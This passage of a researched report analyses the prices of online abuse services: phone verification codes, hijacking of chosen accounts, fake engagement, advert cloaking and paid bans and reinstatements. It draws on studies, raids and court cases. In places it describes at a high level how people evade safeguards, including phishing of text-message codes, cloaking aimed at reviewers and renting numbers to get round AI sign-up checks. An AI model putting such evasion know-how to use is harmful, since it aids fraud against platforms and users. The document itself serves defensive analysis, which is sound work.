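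An index weighted by stock is likely to lean towards the cheap tier, since virtual numbers are easy to acquire in bulk. If a platform got better at spotting them, unsold virtual numbers could pile up and lower the average price even as the effective price rose, so the index could fall because enforcement had improved.

A refund may not cover the full cost of a failed attempt. Registration can fail even after the code arrives, and Dek pointed out that some platforms respond by banning the internet address used. The buyer then needs a new address as well as a new number.

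The price of a code also doesn't reflect anything a platform does after the phone check. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) built software that registered accounts automatically with purchased codes and email addresses. Their study, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, was for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. YouTube had the most expensive codes of the six platforms whose prices they compared, yet its accounts were among the easiest to register automatically because the form had no CAPTCHA. Facebook suspended the accounts as soon as the software created them.

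Ready-made accounts can cost less than the average verification code. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram accounts selling for less than one euro cent in late 2025, while the Cambridge average for an Instagram code was 10 US cents. Merchants presumably register accounts where codes are cheapest, and may be selling off old or poor-quality ones. Either way, a platform cannot infer the cost of abusing it from a single average price.

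### Prices before elections

The *Science* paper also examined eight large platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in countries about to vote. The paper found no link between elections and prices on platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so an account that poses as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, few readers will notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. Campaigns that want to influence an election would therefore push up the price of local codes only on the two messaging apps, which fits what the researchers found.

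Higher demand is the most likely cause, but a messaging app could also have screened new accounts more strictly before a vote, so that fewer numbers passed and the price of those that did went up. Sales figures would help distinguish the two explanations, but the index records vendors' stock rather than their sales.

The increase is also small in dollar terms. At average prices, the 12 percent rise on Telegram adds 11 cents a code, and the 15 percent rise on WhatsApp adds 15 cents. A campaign buying codes for a thousand accounts would have paid an extra $110 to $150. The price rise is a useful warning that somebody is buying codes, but it would hardly deter the buyer.

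### A ban in Russia and the end of SMS-Activate

The averages in the *Science* paper and the university's summary stop in July 2025, so they serve only as a baseline. Since then, the trade has faced new laws, police raids and the loss of a well-known seller. The index's website updates prices daily and charts their history, so readers can see how prices moved after each of these events.

Russia acted first, with a law that took effect on 1 September 2025. According to a Russian prosecutor's explanatory note, the new criminal offences are the illegal use of SIM-farm equipment and organising the transfer of phone numbers or of the information needed to register accounts. Ordinary people may no longer give a SIM card to anyone outside their close family, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (2025).

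Vendors responded to the law by withdrawing Russian numbers. According to the University of Cambridge, those operating from Russia kept selling codes for other countries, at least at first.

Some trade in Russian accounts continued illegally. Caucasian Knot, a news site covering the Caucasus, reported on two residents of Dagestan whom investigators accused of acquiring more than 400 numbers and using them to mass-produce accounts on the social network VKontakte and the messaging app MAX. They allegedly sold the accounts for a little over $600 in cryptocurrency, or about $1.50 per number. Before the law, the average Russian code had cost 8 cents. The comparison is loose because a finished account is worth more than a code and each number may have produced two accounts, but it suggests that Russian numbers had become more valuable.

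The NATO centre's figures give mixed support. Between 2024 and late 2025, the price of a VKontakte account rose more than the price of an account on any other platform, to about 72 euro cents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat higher prices as a sign of greater effort by the platform, though the new law would also have raised prices. But the lowest price of a VKontakte code fell over the same period, which a shortage of numbers should not cause. This is weaker evidence than the account price, because one vendor selling off bad numbers can lower the minimum.

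Any later change in Russian prices will be even harder to interpret. In October 2025 the authorities told carriers to block the codes that Telegram and WhatsApp send to new users, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025). A Russian number that cannot receive the code is useless for those apps, regardless of the law on SIM cards.

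SMS-Activate, which had sold codes from Russia for about ten years, closed four months after the Russian law took effect. Accounts of the closure come mostly from competitors who wanted its customers, and they disagree on basic facts. One rival seller (2026) wrote in a blog post that the site shut down without notice on 29 December 2025. A second rival, which belongs to the same parent company, gives the date as 22 December. Mike Davis, writing on the programmers' site DEV Community, says that the company announced the closure. Estimates of its customer base range from 200,000 active users a month to millions.

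The cause is also uncertain. The first rival says SMS-Activate closed because payment processors and suppliers of message routes cut it off one after another. In a later, more cautious post, the same company attributes the closure to some combination of payment, supply and regulatory pressure. If payments were the main problem, the closure is evidence about card and cryptocurrency processing more than about phone numbers.

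Customers lost their balances but had little trouble finding another supplier. At least two surviving sellers accepted orders in nearly the same format as SMS-Activate, so customers needed to make only small changes to their software. Another seller advertises itself as a next-generation service built on SMS-Activate's technology, but the rival that investigated the closure found no credible evidence of a relaunch under a new name.

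In April 2026 the rival's blog listed four sellers' prices for a US WhatsApp code, from $0.30 to $0.55, so buyers had a choice of suppliers four months after the closure. The blog gives no matching figures from before the closure, so we can't tell whether codes became more expensive. One of the four sellers charged $0.42 and published a success rate of about 31 percent, which works out to $1.35 per working code if it refunded nothing.

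The blog's more important claim, if true, is that most sellers rent their connections from the same few wholesalers, so dozens of brands can vanish together when a wholesaler cuts them off. The company behind the blog has a competing product to promote, which gives it reason to exaggerate its rivals' fragility. But the Cambridge team had independently suspected several large vendors of reselling. If both are right, wholesalers are the chokepoint, and closing a well-known shop will do little.

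### Raids on SIM farms

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a SIM farm with the help of Europol and the Austrian and Estonian authorities. The State Police of Latvia's *International operation SIMcartel* reports that officers seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, five servers and two websites. The service offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries for registering on more than 160 online services. Investigators estimate that customers had used it to create about 50 million accounts.

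That is 1,250 accounts for each card seized, or about eight per card on each of the 160 services. Most platforms would probably not accept the same number that many times, so the operators must have replaced their cards regularly, and the 40,000 were only the ones in the machines that day. The supply of new cards was as important to the business as the equipment.

Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than €700,000 in frozen funds. The operation differed from Twitter's purge because it included arrests. A merchant who loses stock can start again the next day, which is usually impossible from custody.

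In the same month, police in neighbouring Lithuania found a larger stock of cards. Vilnius County Police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes two arrests, nearly 200 devices and about 75,000 SIM cards. The suspects had allegedly travelled around Europe buying cards in bulk from different operators. Police noticed unusually heavy prepaid activity around certain phone masts, but struggled to locate the devices inside large commercial buildings.

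Two operations of this size in adjoining small countries suggest that SIM farms are not scarce. The farms are also hard to hide from carriers, because thousands of active cards have to connect to a mast somewhere. Farm operators could spread the equipment over more buildings, but they would pay more for rent and staff.

Neither police force reports what happened to prices or where the customers went. A Privacy Guides forum discussion of the Latvian case, *Europol dismantles SIM box operation renting numbers for cybercrime*, offers a little evidence. One participant said the closed service offered basically the same thing as another that was still open, and asked how they differed. Others hoped the surviving service would be left alone. The participants were people interested in privacy, not professional fraudsters, but they evidently regarded one seller as a substitute for another.

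### The UK ban

In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge. The law had not yet taken effect when Cambridge published its summary that December, and the researchers proposed using their index to measure its impact. The price of a UK code was already low, at 10 cents in the year to July 2025.

UK numbers were still openly on sale in September 2026. The i Paper reported in *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) that Russian and Chinese firms were offering temporary British numbers, and that thousands of Britons used them for shopping and dating sites, among other things. The article is evidence only that the numbers were available, and UK codes may still have become scarcer or more expensive.

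The firms' location shows the limit of a British ban, though, because it reaches only equipment in Britain. It largely misses anyone who buys British SIM cards and runs them abroad, or who rents virtual British numbers from a business supplier. Rules on who may buy a SIM card or rent a block of numbers would apply wherever the equipment was, and Japan's prices suggest that such rules can work. They would also burden the many people who buy prepaid cards for ordinary reasons, an objection the Privacy Guides participants raised.

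### Codes for AI accounts

The Cambridge index tracks OpenAI in the same category as Amazon's cloud service. Its website shows a current average price for each platform. Neither its methodology nor the university's summary gives the price for OpenAI or mentions Anthropic.

An OpenAI code comes from the same SIM cards as a TikTok or WhatsApp code, so it probably costs between the 10 cents vendors charge for an ordinary platform and the dollar they charge for a messaging app. OpenAI's screening would raise the price within that range. TechRounder's *Why I am seeing this phone number cannot be used for verification*, a how-to article and not a strong source, says that OpenAI rejects landlines and internet phone numbers. If so, buyers would need the more expensive numbers on physical SIM cards.

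Even a price of one dollar per code deters some buyers much more than others. Somebody who registers hundreds of accounts to collect free trials pays it for every account, and it may be the largest cost of each one. If the trial is worth 50 cents of use, the phone check makes the business unprofitable. The code is a minor expense for a customer in a blocked country, who pays it once to get a working subscription, and for a relay operator, who can spread it over everything that customers run through the account before the provider closes it.

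A phone check also does little to enforce a ban on particular countries. A customer in China can rent an American number for about 26 cents or a British one for about 10, at the Cambridge averages. The provider sees a number from a supported country and can't tell from it where the user lives.

A stronger check would test whether the user has the SIM card. Google already does this on Android phones, mainly for messaging, by confirming that the card for a given number is in the device, as Kaspersky's *Your number is verified* explains. If a platform required this check at sign-up, forwarding a code would no longer be enough. A vendor would have to provide a phone with the card in it, or remote control of one. But the check would not work for people who sign up on a computer, and AI companies have turned instead to passports and live selfies.

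## Account takeover for hire

Phone codes also protect existing accounts. When someone signs in from an unfamiliar device, the provider can text a code to the owner's phone and refuse entry without it. This check rarely affects merchants who register accounts in bulk, because they control every account they sell. It matters a great deal in account takeover, where a hijacker gains control of someone else's account, especially when a customer has ordered a particular person's account.

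*Hack for Hire* (Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2019) studied these hijackers by hiring them. The researchers worked with Google, and one of them, Kurt Thomas, had also worked on the Twitter and phone-number studies. For each order, they invented a victim with a Gmail account protected by a strong random password and text-message codes. They filled the inbox with real company emails from a public archive, after changing the names and dates. Each victim also had a website, a mostly private Facebook page, and a spouse or colleague whose address appeared on the site. This gave hijackers several possible ways in and let the researchers see how thoroughly they investigated each victim.

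### Twenty-seven sellers, five attacks

The researchers approached 27 services, most of which advertised in Russian, and asked them to break into 34 accounts. Ten services never replied. Nine declined, some saying they no longer hacked Gmail, although their adverts still offered it. Three were frauds, and two of these never tried to sign in. One displayed a progress bar, said it had the password and asked for money to decrypt it. The other took payment in advance, asked for more to intercept the text message at the phone company, and then stopped answering.

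The other five services made real attempts. The researchers gave them eleven accounts in all and saw attacks on nine. Five orders produced something:

| Order | Advertised price | Price paid | Got past the text-message code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A, first order | $230 | $307 | Yes |
| Seller A, third order | $460 | $460 | Yes |
| Seller B, second order | $383 | $383 | Yes |
| Seller E, first order | $123 | $383 | Yes |
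| Seller C, first order | $92 | $100 | No |

Seller C supplied the correct password, which was useless without the code. The seller asked for extra money to get past the code, took the payment and stopped replying. An account the buyer could read cost $307 to $460, several times the lowest advertised prices.

Sellers who failed didn't ask for payment, so apart from the frauds and some deposits, the price paid was close to the effective price. Four of the five also offered to work through a guarantor, a third party who handles the payment so that neither side can cheat. Buyers of stolen card numbers lacked that protection in the market Herley and Florêncio described.

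Four of the five sellers relied on phishing, or tricking the victim into handing over the password. The fifth emailed malware, which failed. On average, a seller sent about ten emails over one to 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government office or the victim's colleague. The links led to a copy of Google's sign-in page. The better copies asked for the password and then the text-message code, and software immediately tried both on the real site. Two sellers had not prepared for the code, so when Google blocked them, they sent new emails linking to a page that asked for it. Seller E, which had advertised a price of $123, asked for $690 for its second job.

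Sellers A, B and E used the same login software, which hardly changed in eight months, so Google could search its records for other victims. It found 372 accounts that the three had targeted between March and October 2018, about 13 a week. At $384 per account, the sellers would have earned roughly $143,000 in total if every attack had succeeded, but many failed. The search missed people who never typed in their password, but the sellers would seldom have been paid for those attempts. Mirian and colleagues suspected that account hijackers made most of their money elsewhere.

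### How well the login checks worked

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often Google's extra login checks stopped the hijackers who reached them. The sample, from the spring of 2018, covered 300,000 checks shown to bots, about 51,000 shown to phishers and 453 shown to attackers targeting a specific victim.

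| Check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |

A prompt shows the owner where the login is coming from and asks for approval, so an alert owner can notice a request from the wrong country, whereas a text message contains only a code. A security key is a small device that checks the website's address before it responds, so a copy of Google's page gets nothing it can use. In *New research*, a post on Google's security blog, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) reported that targeted phishing had caught nobody who relied solely on security keys.

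The perfect scores are less certain than they look because few attackers in the sample faced a security key, and the margin of error for bulk phishing is 28 percentage points. Some bots may also have only tested whether a password worked, without trying to pass the check, which would make every defence against them look more effective than it was.

The percentages also describe single checks, while the three sellers who shared software tried each account a median of seven times. If a text-message code stopped 76 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, attackers would get past it on about 85 percent of accounts within seven tries. Google's records show that those sellers produced a valid code for only 34 percent of the accounts where they needed one. The 76 and 34 percent figures come from different groups of attackers, but the gap between 85 and 34 percent suggests that people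 who ignore the first fake page usually ignore later ones too.

Google could not demand the strongest check every time, because 38 percent of ordinary users did not have their phone to hand when Google challenged them in an experiment.

### Did better defences raise the price?

Seller A's advertised price for a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018, after peaking briefly at $461 that February. Mirian and colleagues suggested that better defences make each attack more expensive and may also drive customers away, so the seller has to recover the cost of its software from fewer sales.

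It is unclear how much Google's defences contributed to the rise in Seller A's Gmail price. Sellers B and C kept their advertised prices steady throughout. Seller A's price for Yahoo accounts rose largely in step with its Gmail price, which Google's defences alone would not explain. Google also announced the login protections most directly aimed at this kind of attack in October 2018, after most of the increase. But Seller A's prices for Russian email accounts barely moved, so it was not charging more for everything.

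A comparison between sellers is more convincing. In October 2018, sellers A and B, who could get past text-message codes, advertised Gmail accounts at about $385. Seller E, who also could, had charged $383. Sellers C and D, who could not, advertised $92 and $77. The ability to get past the codes seems to have added about $300 to the price, though there were only five sellers and the low advertised prices may have been bait.

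Prices seem to have risen again afterwards. Mirian's later article, also called *Hack for Hire*, reported that two services had nearly doubled their Gmail prices since Google introduced its new protections, but that nobody knew whether the protections were the cause. Thomas and Moscicki put the usual fee at about $750 in May 2019, which would fit a doubling from $384.

Prices in older adverts were much lower. WeLiveSecurity's *The surprising fees hackers charge for their services* (2015) gives $90 for a Gmail account, and SecurityWeek cites a Dell survey that found $129. Many of those sellers may have been unable to deliver, since most of the 27 in the Gmail study never tried. All these prices are at least seven years old and are weak evidence of what the service costs today.

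### Why a chosen account costs so much

A fake Twitter account cost four cents because a merchant could write a program once and run it thousands of times. To hijack a particular account, a seller has to negotiate with a customer, do some research and send emails for several weeks in the hope that the victim makes a mistake. If the victim never does, the seller usually earns nothing, so the price of a successful job has to cover the failed ones.

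Customers pay most of the premium to choose the victim. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected prices from two markets that sold accounts hijacked in bulk, mostly through malware that copies saved passwords. The median prices were $5 and $7. Those thieves take whatever their malware collects, and buyers pick from the stock. Buyers of stolen AI keys can also pick from stock, since any working key will do, but a customer who wants a particular person's email can't substitute another account.

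### Stolen usernames and stolen phone numbers

Some hijackers target an account for its username. Short, simple names on Instagram and Twitter, known as "OG" (for "original gangster") names, are status symbols. According to CyberScoop, Facebook said that ordinary words of two to four letters sold for $5,000 to $40,000. Only one person can hold each name, so sellers cannot create more.

This trade also has specialists. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) used posts on a hacking forum to link what members bought to what they later sold. One member paid for a doxing service, which digs up a person's private details, and then sold a stolen OG account.

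At these prices a thief can afford to attack the phone company instead of the login page. In a SIM swap, the thief gets the company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the thief holds, and then receives the victim's login codes without the victim having to click on anything. Vice reported that username thieves did this by tricking or bribing phone company employees, or by getting malware into the company's systems.

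This was displacement in the sense that text-message codes gave thieves a reason to want the victim's phone number. Doerfler and colleagues suggested that SIM swaps might partly explain why text-message codes failed more often than prompts, since no similar remote attack works against a prompt. But nobody has tracked individual hijackers switching to SIM swaps. The sellers who broke into the decoy Gmail accounts all got the code by phishing, and the only seller who proposed going through the phone company was a fraud. SIM swapping seems to have attracted thieves seeking valuable usernames and cryptocurrency more than those working for a few hundred dollars.

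In February 2021 Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter jointly seized hundreds of accounts linked to the username trade, as Krebs on Security reported. Facebook suspended about 400 and sent the traders legal warnings. Seizing a rare name should do more lasting damage than suspending a fake account, because the seller cannot make another and the buyer may lose thousands of dollars. There are no before-and-after prices to test this, but the main forum for the trade kept growing. Have I Been Pwned, a site that catalogues data breaches, counted 348,000 email addresses in a leak from the forum in April 2021 and 529,000 in another in July 2022. Those totals show that new people kept registering, but not how many members were still active or how many names they stole. Earlier leaks from the forum, which had poor security, had helped to identify the people behind several major thefts.

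### Arrests and falling losses

Police and prosecutors have since pursued SIM swappers directly. In June 2026, Polish police arrested four people accused of breaking into phone companies' business partners to take over victims' numbers (SC Media, *4 arrested in Poland for SIM-swapping and cryptocurrency theft*, 2026). That September, an American court sentenced a former AT&T shop worker to 16 months in prison for selling criminals access to the company's network, which they used to take over customers' numbers (McNamara, *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000*, 2026).

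In November 2026, a British man was sentenced to six years in federal prison. He conspired to break into at least a dozen companies through text-message phishing and to steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). Stenlund (2026), in *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*, identifies him as a member of Scattered Spider, a hacking group that also used SIM swaps.

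Reported losses have fallen sharply. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures for SIM swaps, from which the average follows:

| Year | Complaints | Total losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

Complaints fell by only a tenth, so SIM swapping remained about as common but brought in much less per victim. Arrests may have removed the most capable thieves. Phone companies may have tightened their checks, or wealthy people may have stopped relying on text-message codes. A few very large thefts in 2023 could also account for much of the drop in losses.

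In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about another kind of takeover, in which criminals posed as a bank's support staff to get into customers' accounts. Losses were $359.7 million, or over $76,000 per complaint, more than four times the average for a SIM swap. The FBI's report has no earlier figures for this fraud, so we can't tell from it whether SIM swappers moved into it.

### Effort that cannot be reused

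Prices for hijacked Gmail accounts suggest that a defence should raise prices permanently if beating it takes fresh human effort for each target, but not if someone can beat it once and reuse the method. This also matters for AI companies. Sellers A, B and E shared the software that handled text-message codes, but someone still had to persuade each victim to type one in, and their prices stayed in the hundreds of dollars. Google's phone check for new accounts involved no victim, and merchants who found a source of free phone numbers could reuse it until Google intervened.

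CAPTCHAs are a clear exception. Each one took fresh human effort, but solving them still became cheap because almost anyone could do it. Human effort therefore keeps prices high only when it is hard to hire, either because it takes skill or because it depends on one particular person. SIM swapping is also an exception, because a thief who has bought access from one phone company employee can use it against many customers without persuading any of them.

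The evidence is also too weak to support "for good." The Gmail study's price records cover less than two years, and two of the three sellers with reliable prices never changed them.

An AI jailbreak that anyone can copy resembles the shared login software, except that the user doesn't have to persuade a victim. An identity check requires a real person for every account, which should keep the price up. But any willing stranger may be enough, and if sellers can recruit strangers as cheaply as CAPTCHA services did, the price will fall in the same way.

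## Fake engagement, hidden adverts and paid reinstatement

Most people who buy fake or hijacked accounts want them for what the accounts can do. Some sellers offer the result directly, such as a post with a thousand likes, an advert that gets past review, or the return of a banned account. Like someone who buys a jailbreak, the customer is paying to get a wrong decision from a moderation system.

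### Six rounds of buying likes

The NATO centre in Riga has bought fake engagement six times since 2019. Each time, its researchers put harmless, apolitical posts on accounts they had created and paid sellers for likes, comments, views, shares or followers. Four weeks later, they counted how much of the engagement was still there.

| Round | Spent | Posts | Sellers | Fake engagements | Still up after four weeks |
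|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 105 | 16 | 54,380 | about 80% |
| 2020 | €300 | 39 | 3 | 337,768 | over 98% |
| 2021 | €279 | 46 | 3 | 114,061 | over 96% |
| 2022 | €168 | 44 | 5 | 27,309 | over 93% |
| 2024 | €58 | 44 | 6 | 24,258 | 86% |
| 2025 | €252 | 126 | 10 | about 99,000 | 43% to 100%, by platform |

*Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019) used 16 sellers to compare sellers as well as platforms. *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (Bay, Dek and colleagues, 2020) and *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay, Fredheim and colleagues, 2022) each used only three Russian firms that the researchers knew to be reliable. These two rounds therefore show what a competent seller can deliver, and a careless buyer may do worse. The 2025 cost is uncertain because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also give €252 as the cost of a separate test with adverts.

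The apparent steady progress after 2020 in the last column partly reflects what the researchers bought. Views made up 96 percent of the engagement they bought in 2020, 58 percent in 2022 and 34 percent in 2024, and in 2020 only YouTube had any real defence against fake views. Excluding views, the platforms did worse in 2021, when just over 86 percent of the purchased engagement survived, up from just over 80 percent in 2020.

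Removal rates varied widely by platform. In autumn 2025, X removed 57 percent of the fake engagement within four weeks, YouTube 44 percent, VKontakte 30 percent, Facebook 21 percent, Instagram 16 percent and Bluesky none. TikTok removed either 17 or 32 percent, as the study's text and table disagree. A year earlier, X had removed 38 percent, YouTube 21 percent and no other platform more than 7 percent.

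The counts of suspended accounts that platforms often publish are a poor substitute for these figures, because a customer who paid for likes loses nothing if the likes remain after the account that gave them is removed. In 2025 VKontakte removed 96 percent of the accounts that had delivered the engagement but left 70 percent of the engagement in place. Bluesky removed 55 percent of the accounts and none of the engagement.

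Company representatives told the researchers that purchases this small fall below their thresholds, and that their systems would catch a larger campaign. Bay and colleagues answered that buyers have adapted by spreading their orders over more accounts, posts and time. The companies' objection limits what the experiments can show about big campaigns, but it does little to weaken the findings about the ordinary customer, who wants a few hundred likes.

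### Did prices follow removals?

The centre also tracks the price of a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. Bay and colleagues published the 2020 prices, and the marketing news site PPC Land lists the 2025 prices.

| Platform | Removed, 2020 | Removed, 2025 | Basket, 2020 | Basket, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (then Twitter) | 26% | 57% | €10.44 | €12.08 |
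| YouTube | 3% | 44% | €11.12 | €12.05 (doubtful) |
| Facebook | 3% | 21% | €8.41 | €2.73 |
| TikTok | under 1% | 17% or 32% | €2.73 | €2.36 |
| Instagram | 8% | 16% | €1.24 | €1.73 |

In 2025, ranking the seven platforms from most engagement removed to least gave the same order as ranking them from most expensive basket to cheapest, if the lower figure for TikTok is used. The basket cost €3.52 on VKontakte and €1.41 on Bluesky. Seven platforms is a small sample, and demand differs between them, but this is the pattern to expect if removals cost sellers money.

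The link mostly disappears over time. All five platforms in the table removed more in 2025 than in 2020, yet the basket got cheaper on two of them, and its price on Facebook fell by two-thirds. On X, the price rose by 16 percent, less than general inflation in the euro area over those five years.

The rounds in between don't show a consistent link between removal rates and prices either. The best evidence for a link is TikTok in 2021, when removals rose from almost nothing to 15 percent and the price of fake engagement doubled. But *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook had become the most expensive platform to manipulate in a year when more than 99 percent of the fake engagement there survived. YouTube's price had meanwhile dropped to about a third of its 2018 level, although its removals were improving. In the 2024 round, Bergmanis-Korāts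 and colleagues found better removal on most platforms and lower prices on all of them except VKontakte.

The price series has problems too. YouTube's price fell to a third of its 2018 level, or roughly €4, then fell again by 2024 and rose only "slightly" in 2025. Those changes can't produce €12.05, so either that figure or the older series is wrong. The centre also switched from averaging five sellers' prices to taking the median of six, so small changes between rounds mean little.

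The list price may be the wrong measure. Dividing it by the share of engagement that survived gives an effective price on X of about €14 in 2020 and €28 in 2025, although the list price hardly changed. On Facebook, the effective price fell from just under €9 to about €3.40. This calculation assumes that likes, comments, views and followers all survive at the same rate. It also overstates the loss to a customer who needed the likes only for the first few hours, while people were still looking at the post.

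Sellers replace much of the fake engagement that platforms remove. In 2020 Facebook sometimes removed up to 90 percent of the fake views on a post, and the sellers replaced them. Sellers also began to deliver orders gradually to avoid detection, and hired people to write Facebook comments once software could no longer do it reliably. By 2022 they were increasingly delivering more than customers ordered, to allow for losses. This costs little because likes are so cheap. In 2021, €10 bought nearly 25,000 Instagram likes, so replacing half of a thousand-like order would have cost about 20 cents at retail prices.

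Slower delivery is probably the platforms' more useful achievement. Sellers completed about 96 percent of the 2024 order within 72 hours, compared with 76.5 percent of the 2025 order. A late order loses most of its value for a buyer trying to sway an argument that will be over by tomorrow, even if the price and the survival rate stay the same.

None of this has driven sellers out. Bay and colleagues followed six large sellers that had each traded for around ten years, typically with 10 to 30 staff. They also cite interviews by Johan Lindquist, whose informants described more than 300 suppliers of fake accounts and many more resellers, with automatic links between their ordering systems. With that many suppliers, there is no obvious small group whose removal would stop the trade.

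Sales figures are scarce. Latvia's financial intelligence unit, which helped with the 2025 study, traced about $265,000 in payments to one seller, apparently Russian, through a single cryptocurrency address over 26 months. The seller's revenue dropped sharply after the 2024 elections. The simplest explanation is lower demand, but anyone who had introduced a new defence that winter might easily have mistaken the drop for its effect.

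### Adverts that show reviewers something else

A seller of fake diet pills can buy likes, but an advert reaches more people because the platform distributes it. Before an advert runs, Facebook reviews it and the web page it links to, mostly by automated means. Advertisers evade this check by cloaking, in which software on their own server classifies each visitor as a reviewer or a customer, then shows reviewers a harmless page and customers the real one.

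In April 2020 Facebook sued Basant Gajjar, who it said had sold cloaking software under the name LeadCloak since 2016. According to Facebook's *Complaint; Demand for Jury Trial* (2020), monthly plans cost $399 to $1,999, depending on the number of campaigns, and other customers paid by the click. One advert led Facebook's reviewers to a page selling sweaters, while about 425 ordinary users who clicked on it over two days saw a fake Fox News article promoting a dietary supplement. Another, aimed at Denmark in March 2020, showed reviewers steel spoons and showed 4,202 users a bitcoin scheme that exploited the pandemic.

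The software cost far more than the accounts it protected. A subscription was $399. In 2025, according to PPC Land, the NATO centre's researchers could buy an account ready to run adverts for €1.44 on Facebook or Instagram, €3.59 on TikTok and €12.93 on YouTube. Ordinary fake accounts cost even less, at a few cents each. An advertiser whose account is disabled can buy another, so Facebook had good reason to go after the supplier of the software.

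Facebook sued Gajjar for breach of contract. He had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, and had therefore agreed to terms that forbid people to evade advert review or help others do so. Such a claim works only against a seller who has accepted the terms, and a more careful seller might not have. Facebook also disabled the accounts of customers it could identify, and *Addressing Deceptive Advertising Practices* (Romero, 2020) said the suit would help the company identify more of them.

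LeadCloak did close. Law360's *Facebook, Inc. et al v. Gajjar* (2020) records that Gajjar's lawyers asked to leave the case in November 2021, about nineteen months after Facebook filed it, saying that the business had shut down and there was no money left to pay them. They complained that Facebook had set out to ruin him financially, and the lawsuit seems to have done so.

The trade continued without him. In February 2026 Meta (2026), as Facebook's parent company is now called, still described cloaking as a problem and announced new AI tools to detect it. It had also filed another suit, this time against an advertiser based in Vietnam that used cloaking. The advertiser allegedly offered heavily discounted Longchamp goods to anyone who completed a survey, never delivered them, and charged the victims' cards repeatedly.

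Nobody tracked LeadCloak's customers or recorded what rival sellers charged after it closed, so we don't know how many customers gave up cloaking. The effect on the whole trade was probably too small to detect. Facebook's complaint tied the software to hundreds of adverts over roughly two years, on platforms where users create millions of adverts every week.

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam adverts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026) reports that the county's lawyer put that revenue at about $7 billion a year. The county also alleges that a Meta team working on scams from China cut scam revenue more than the company wanted, and that scam adverts surged again after Meta disbanded the team in 2024 (Top Class Actions, 2026). These are one side's allegations, and Meta says it fights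 scams aggressively. If they are true, sustained detection reduced the abuse, the abuse returned when detection stopped, and Meta had a financial reason to stop detecting it.

### Paying for a ban, and paying to undo it

Other sellers use a platform's enforcement against its users. In August 2021 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that sellers were offering to get almost any Instagram account banned for about $60. They did it by filing false reports, for example that an account was impersonating someone or promoting self-harm. People then contacted some victims and offered to restore their accounts for $3,500 to $4,000.

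False reports work surprisingly well, given that true ones mostly fail. In 2020 the NATO centre's researchers reported 499 accounts that had just sold them fake engagement, and 482 were still active five days later. In 2025 no platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts they reported. Fredheim and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Platforms told them that they tend to wait until complaints about an account reach a threshold. One honest user rarely reaches it, but a seller who can file complaints in bulk, in the categories that platforms treat as urgent, presumably can.

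Restoring an account cost about 60 times as much as getting it banned. One reason is that a ban requires only a mistake by an automated system, while a restoration usually requires a person to review the case or reverse the ban. Another is that the victim is desperate and may be trying to recover a livelihood, while the buyer of a ban is settling a score.

A seller who gets accounts banned can also create customers for his reinstatement service. In 2023, ProPublica investigated a seller who had reportedly made hundreds of thousands of dollars by exploiting weaknesses in Instagram's enforcement. He got people's accounts banned and also offered to restore accounts for a fee.

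Many customers for reinstatement have done nothing wrong, unlike most buyers of fake likes or cloaking, who know they are breaking the rules. Strict automated enforcement will keep producing such customers even if it is very accurate. Twitter's 2013 purge made about 6 apparent mistakes per 100,000 suspensions. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion accounts in the first quarter of 2019, according to figures in Bay and Fredheim. At Twitter's error rate, that would be about 130,000 mistakes in three months. The real number could be far from this, since platforms catch many fakes within minutes of registration and make their worst mistakes with established users. But when platforms disable this many accounts, even a tiny error rate can leave many people with a genuine grievance.

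Whether those people pay for reinstatement depends on how well the official appeal works. Someone who earns $2,000 a month through an Instagram account loses about $500 if an employee reviews the case and restores the account within a week, so they have no reason to pay anyone. If the only response is an automated rejection, the account may be gone for good, and paying $4,000 to get it back would take two months' income. A weaker official appeal makes an unofficial one worth more, so sellers can afford to pay more to someone inside the company.

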